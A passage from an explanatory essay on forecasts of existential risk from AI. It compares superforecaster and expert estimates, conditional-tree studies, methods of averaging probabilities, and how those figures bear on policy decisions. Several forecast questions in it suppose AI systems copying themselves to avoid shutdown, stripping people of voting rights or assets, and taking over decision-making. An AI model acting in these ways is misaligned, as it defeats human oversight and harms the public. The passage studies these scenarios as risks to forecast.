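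1 − 0.7^(77/1000) = 2.7%.

They put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, about 23 times lower. They must have expected most of the danger to come later, to take forms less severe than extinction or permanent collapse, or both.

The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Both groups expected very capable AI this century, so they disagreed mainly about what would happen after it arrived. Some sceptics thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do great harm, and that many tasks would still need people. Sceptics were also more confident that society would respond in time.

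The two groups disagree about more than timing. The worried participants put the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity before 2100 at 32%, and the sceptics put it at 1%. So the sceptics' low figure for existential catastrophe was not just due to expecting a few people to survive.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace some of the disagreement between sceptical and worried participants to broader views about how the world works. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried participants started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. A track record on questions about the coming year gives some support to the sceptics' starting point, but no scored question has covered how quickly the world would change after AI overtook people at most mental work.

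### Early events that would change an estimate

The institute also asked experts directly which events they would watch for. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each person first estimated the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, using the same limit of 5,000 survivors as the XPT. They then named an event that they considered at least 10% likely and that would change this estimate a lot. Next, they supposed that the event had happened and named a later one, so the answers formed a branching diagram, or conditional tree. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their view of the risk.

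The researchers ranked the questions by their value of information, which depends on how likely an event is and how much it would change someone's estimate. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and the chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030 at 35%. The forecaster would put the risk of catastrophe at 28% if that happens and 15.7% if it does not. Learning the answer to the 2030 question lowers the forecaster's expected logarithmic score on the catastrophe question from 0.500 to 0.490. Knowing whether the catastrophe happens would lower it to zero, so the 2030 question provides about 2% of that information.

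One of the best questions in the 2024 study was whether AI systems would take important powers away from people by 2030. Qualifying events included AI systems keeping at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or freezing assets that affect at least 1% of its population for more than a year. Based on the superforecasters' answers, this question scored an average of 3.55% of the maximum value. A question about whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and meet an ineffectual response scored highest, at 6.34%. The best of ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites scored 0.28%.

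Interviewing experts seems to be a good way to find useful questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were rated on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, though the ratings come from only eight people making quick and difficult judgements. Even the best question leaves more than nine-tenths of the uncertainty in place. Ten questions that each provided 3.55% of what a forecaster would need to know would together provide only about a third of it, even if none of their information overlapped.

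Superforecasters also put the most value on questions about concrete harm caused by AI, while experts gave more weight to whether AI had become very capable or whether researchers had managed to align it. An event that changed one group's estimates might barely change the other's. Because all the experts were worried and all the superforecasters were relatively sceptical, McCaslin and colleagues could not tell whether the groups differed because of their views on risk or because of their training.

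Conditional trees give superforecasters' proven skill a clearer role. Many of the early events have probabilities in the range where superforecasters have a good record, and researchers can score those forecasts when the questions resolve. They cannot score the estimates of how likely extinction is if each event happens, but they can check whether people revise their extinction estimates as they said they would. If a sceptic said a certain event would move them from 0.1% to 1%, then stayed at 0.1% when it happened, others would have good reason to doubt the original figure.

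## How to weigh the two estimates in a decision

Governments and funders have to make some decisions about AI before early events can show which group is closer to the truth. They can combine the two estimates into one or look for choices that make sense under both, though some critics would prefer that they use neither.

### Averaging the two figures

The simplest average gives each group a weight. If the superforecasters get weight w, the combined estimate is

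w × 0.38% + (1 − w) × 3%.

This is below 1% only if w is more than about 76%. Equal weights give 1.69%.

Another method takes the geometric mean of the odds. A probability of 0.38% corresponds to odds of 1 to 262, and 3% to odds of 1 to 32. The square root of 262 × 32 is about 92, and odds of 1 to 92 correspond to a probability of 1.07%. With this method, the superforecasters need only about 53% of the weight to bring the result below 1%.

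| Weight on superforecasters | Average of probabilities | Geometric average of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.35% | 1.80% |
| 50% | 1.69% | 1.07% |
| 75% | 1.04% | 0.64% |
| 90% | 0.64% | 0.47% |

The 75% row uses Clancy's three-in-four confidence in the superforecasters, the only explicit weighting in the literature discussed here. He chose that weight for biological risk, and his argument doesn't establish that it also applies to AI. If it did, the ordinary average would be 1.04%, just above the 1% threshold.

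Even with a quarter of the weight, the experts' figure accounts for nearly three quarters of that 1.04%. The effect is stronger for biological risk, where Clancy estimated that the experts put the annual extinction risk at 140 times the superforecasters' figure. With his weights, the average would be about 36 times the superforecasters' figure, although he thinks the superforecasters are probably right.

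So a person can be 75% confident that the risk is below 1% and still have an overall probability above 1%. This average is what that person should expect given their doubts about both groups, but it adds no new evidence about the risk.

The 76% threshold also depends on which participants are counted. Among those who answered the follow-up survey, the tournament medians were 0.225% for superforecasters and 2% for experts, so the superforecasters would need only 56% of the weight. The Forecasting Research Institute's short-run scores for the two groups are too close to help set the weights.

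### Why the two averages differ

An ordinary average depends mostly on the larger number. If the superforecasters had said 0.0038% instead of 0.38%, the ordinary average would have fallen only from 1.69% to 1.50%. The geometric average would have fallen from 1.07% to 0.11%, because it responds to proportional changes.

The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes a case where the ordinary average of several experts' probabilities is exactly right. One expert has taken all the available evidence into account, the others add nothing useful, and nobody can tell which expert is the good one. Clancy's weighting has this form because he asks how likely it is that one group is right and not the other.

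The essay also points out that averaging odds can produce probabilities that do not add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and three experts each give 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. Averaging the odds gives each outcome 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. A reader replied that one can rescale the results to total 100%, but the author answered that the probability of an outcome would then depend on whether anyone had also asked about the others.

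The case for taking the geometric average of the odds is that a very low estimate may contain real information, which the ordinary average almost ignores. Another reader gave the example of ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say one in 100 million, and the tenth says one in ten. The ordinary average is about 1%, which would make a cheap ticket look like a bargain, while the geometric average is about one in 20 million.

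A further reply used the same numbers in an example where the high estimate deserves most of the weight instead. Ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a particular genetic sequence within a year. Nine work out how rarely such a sequence would occur by chance and say one in 100 million. The tenth looks up the sequence, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says one in ten. The AI experts could be like the person who misunderstood the lottery or like the one who looked up the sequence, and we can't determine which by applying a formula to the numbers alone.

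According to readers of the essay, averaging odds has worked better than averaging probabilities for yes-or-no questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. That is a good reason to average odds on similar questions, but a weaker one for extinction, where nobody can check whether the lowest estimates are well informed or careless.

Pettigrew and Weisberg show in *Geometric Pooling* that the right method also depends on what people report. Suppose two people start with the same open-minded view of a coin. One sees 70 heads in 100 tosses, and the other sees 30 heads in a different 100. If they combine their full beliefs about the coin's bias geometrically, the result is what someone would believe after seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses. That belief is correctly centered at 50%, but it reflects only half of the 200 tosses. An ordinary average does worse because it has two peaks, near 30% and 70%,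 even though the two people together saw equal numbers of heads and tails.

But if the two people report only their probabilities that the next toss will land heads, the ordinary average of those probabilities matches the result of combining their full beliefs geometrically. XPT participants also reported single probabilities, so the coin example gives no reason to average their odds. The comparison is loose, however, because the two people had seen different tosses, while the XPT groups had discussed much of the same evidence and interpreted it differently.

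Both methods also assume that the answer lies between the two figures. That assumption can be wrong even when everyone reasons well. Suppose an event starts with a 10% chance, and two experts each find independent evidence that raises their estimate to 25%. Each piece of evidence triples the odds, so together they raise the probability to 50%. Karger warned Rodriguez and Harris that the XPT groups' estimates could both be too high or both be too low.

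### What the medians hide

Each group's figure is an average, and a different type of average could have given a very different number. If three forecasters say 0.01%, 0.38% and 10%, their median is 0.38% but their mean is about 3.5%. Changing the highest answer to 50% would leave the median unchanged but raise the mean to nearly 17%.

The XPT forecasts varied even more widely. Among the superforecasters, the highest estimate of AI extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examines all participants' answers together. Seven participants, six of them superforecasters, gave AI extinction a probability of exactly zero. Without the zeros, the estimate at the 95th percentile was still 489,000 times the one at the 5th.

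The same analysis averages the nonzero answers in four ways, using the median, the mean, the geometric mean of the probabilities and the geometric mean of the odds. The highest result was about 22 times the lowest. The choice of average therefore made a larger difference than the eightfold gap between the medians of the superforecasters and the AI experts.

The experts' mean must also be higher than their median. A quarter of them gave at least 12%, another quarter at least 3%, and another at least 0.25%. Even if the remaining quarter had all said zero, the mean would be at least 3.8%.

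Medians are still worth reporting because they are less sensitive to extreme answers, including typing errors and answers from people who misunderstood the question. With 88 superforecasters, a single answer of 50% adds 0.57 percentage points to the mean, which is more than their median. A single answer of zero makes a geometric average zero.

But a decision that depends on expected harm needs the mean if each forecaster is equally likely to be right. Someone who trusts the three forecasters above equally should use their mean of 3.5% rather than their median of 0.38%, though this doesn't apply to someone who thinks the 10% answer was a blunder. Using the median means treating extreme answers mostly as noise, which is reasonable for most surveys but harder to justify when those answers may reflect real disagreement.

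### Testing a decision with both figures

Karger advised trying both figures in the decision to see whether the best choice changes. If the same choice is best at 0.3% and at 3%, the decision-maker does not have to settle which group is right. If the best choice changes, Karger thinks that is a reason to be less confident in it.

With a world population of eight billion, 0.38% implies about 30 million expected deaths and 3% implies 240 million. Suppose a precaution would reduce the risk by one hundredth of its current size, for example from 3% to 2.97%. It would prevent about 300,000 expected deaths according to the superforecasters' figure, or 2.4 million according to the experts'. Suppose also that a government would spend up to $1 million to prevent one expected death, a round number chosen only for illustration. Whether the precaution is worth its cost then depends on the figure as follows:

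| Cost of the precaution | Risk needed to justify it | At 0.38% | At 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0.125% | Worth it | Worth it |
| $1 trillion | 1.25% | Not worth it | Worth it |
| $5 trillion | 6.25% | Not worth it | Not worth it |

The dispute between the groups changes the decision only for the precaution that costs $1 trillion. That precaution is worth its cost at the equal-weight average of the probabilities (1.69%), but not at the geometric average (1.07%) or the average with Clancy's weights (1.04%).

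The $100 billion precaution is worth its cost at both estimates, but it could still be a mistake, because it is worth only $8 billion if the true risk is 0.01%. If the true risk is 10%, even the $5 trillion precaution is worth its cost. A careful decision-maker would therefore also try figures above and below the two estimates.

The effect of a precaution may be as uncertain as the risk. If the $1 trillion precaution cut the risk by a tenth instead of a hundredth, it would be worth its cost at both estimates. When the effect is that uncertain, research into how well the precaution works could be more useful than further argument over whether the risk is 0.38% or 3%.

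Some decisions depend on a fixed limit instead of a calculation of costs and benefits. Karger gave the example of a policy to keep the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 below 5%. The world already meets that target if the superforecasters' estimate of about 2% is right, but it would have to cut the risk by more than half if the experts' estimate of 12% is right.

### When attitudes to risk matter more

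Sometimes the choice between the groups matters less than how much risk people will accept. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how large a chance of extinction would be worth taking for the wealth that advanced AI might bring. They imagine a planner who wants the best for humanity and can choose whether to develop AI that does all economically valuable work better than people. If the AI takes over decision-making, either the economy grows by 30% a year instead of 1.75%, or everyone dies at once.

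In Growiec and Prettner's model, the acceptable risk of extinction depends mainly on risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With a risk aversion of 1.5, which they consider realistic, and a 3% annual discount on future welfare, the model's planner accepts at most a 0.28% chance of extinction, so both estimates (0.38% and 3%) are too high. With a risk aversion of 1, the limit is about 45%, and both are acceptable. None of the limits in their table for this kind of risk falls between the two estimates.

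The decision looks more robust than it is because the calculation covered only four levels of risk aversion. Repeating it with a risk aversion of 1.4 gives a limit of about 0.8%. The superforecasters' estimate is within that limit, but the experts' is not.

The limits also apply to the risk once AI has taken over, while the XPT figures account for the chance that this never happens. As an illustration, Growiec and Prettner split the 0.38% figure into a 20% chance that such AI arrives, a 10% chance that it then takes over, and a 19% chance of disaster after a takeover. Someone could therefore accept the superforecasters' estimate and still consider a takeover far too dangerous to allow.

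With a risk aversion of 1, the model's planner would give up about 7.6% of consumption every year to remove an immediate 0.38% risk, and about 46% to remove a 3% risk. Either amount is far more than the world spends on AI safety, which Growiec and Prettner put at close to zero percent of global consumption. More spending would therefore be worthwhile at either level of risk, but the most it could be worth is about six times higher at 3%. Both amounts assume that the money would remove the risk completely, which no existing safety programme can guarantee.

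### Whether to use the numbers at all

Narayanan and Kapoor regard such probabilities as guesses and would reject basing policy on these calculations. A small change in the guess can reverse the recommendation.

Karger replies that decision-makers already rely on forecasts, whether or not they state them. He observed that speakers at congressional hearings on AI assume the risks are large enough to matter but rarely say how large they think the risks are. In the example above, a government that accepted the other assumptions but refused the $100 billion precaution would be acting as if the risk were below 0.125%, and stating that probability would let other people challenge it.

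People can use the same word for very different probabilities. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about extinction from AI. Asked whether that meant a zero chance, she said it was perhaps 15%, five times the XPT experts' median. A listener who heard only the word "optimist" could easily have assumed she agreed with the superforecasters.

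This is a good argument for stating probabilities, but a weaker one for basing policy on them alone. A government's refusal to pay for a precaution does not reveal one exact probability, because the government may doubt that the precaution would work or object to how the costs would be shared. Karger also acknowledged that policymakers find it hard to rely on a number from a group of strangers without an explanation of the reasoning.

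Clancy takes a view between these positions. He uses his three-in-four judgement to estimate a roughly 6% chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk. But he is reluctant to multiply that chance by the value of humanity's future, because he distrusts models that go so far beyond past experience. He recommends pursuing faster science and reducing its dangers as largely separate goals, each with its own policies.

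Karger suggested that people who disagree about the size of the risk might still agree on what to do, such as making AI developers liable for harm. Researchers could test this without waiting until 2100 by asking both groups which policies they support.
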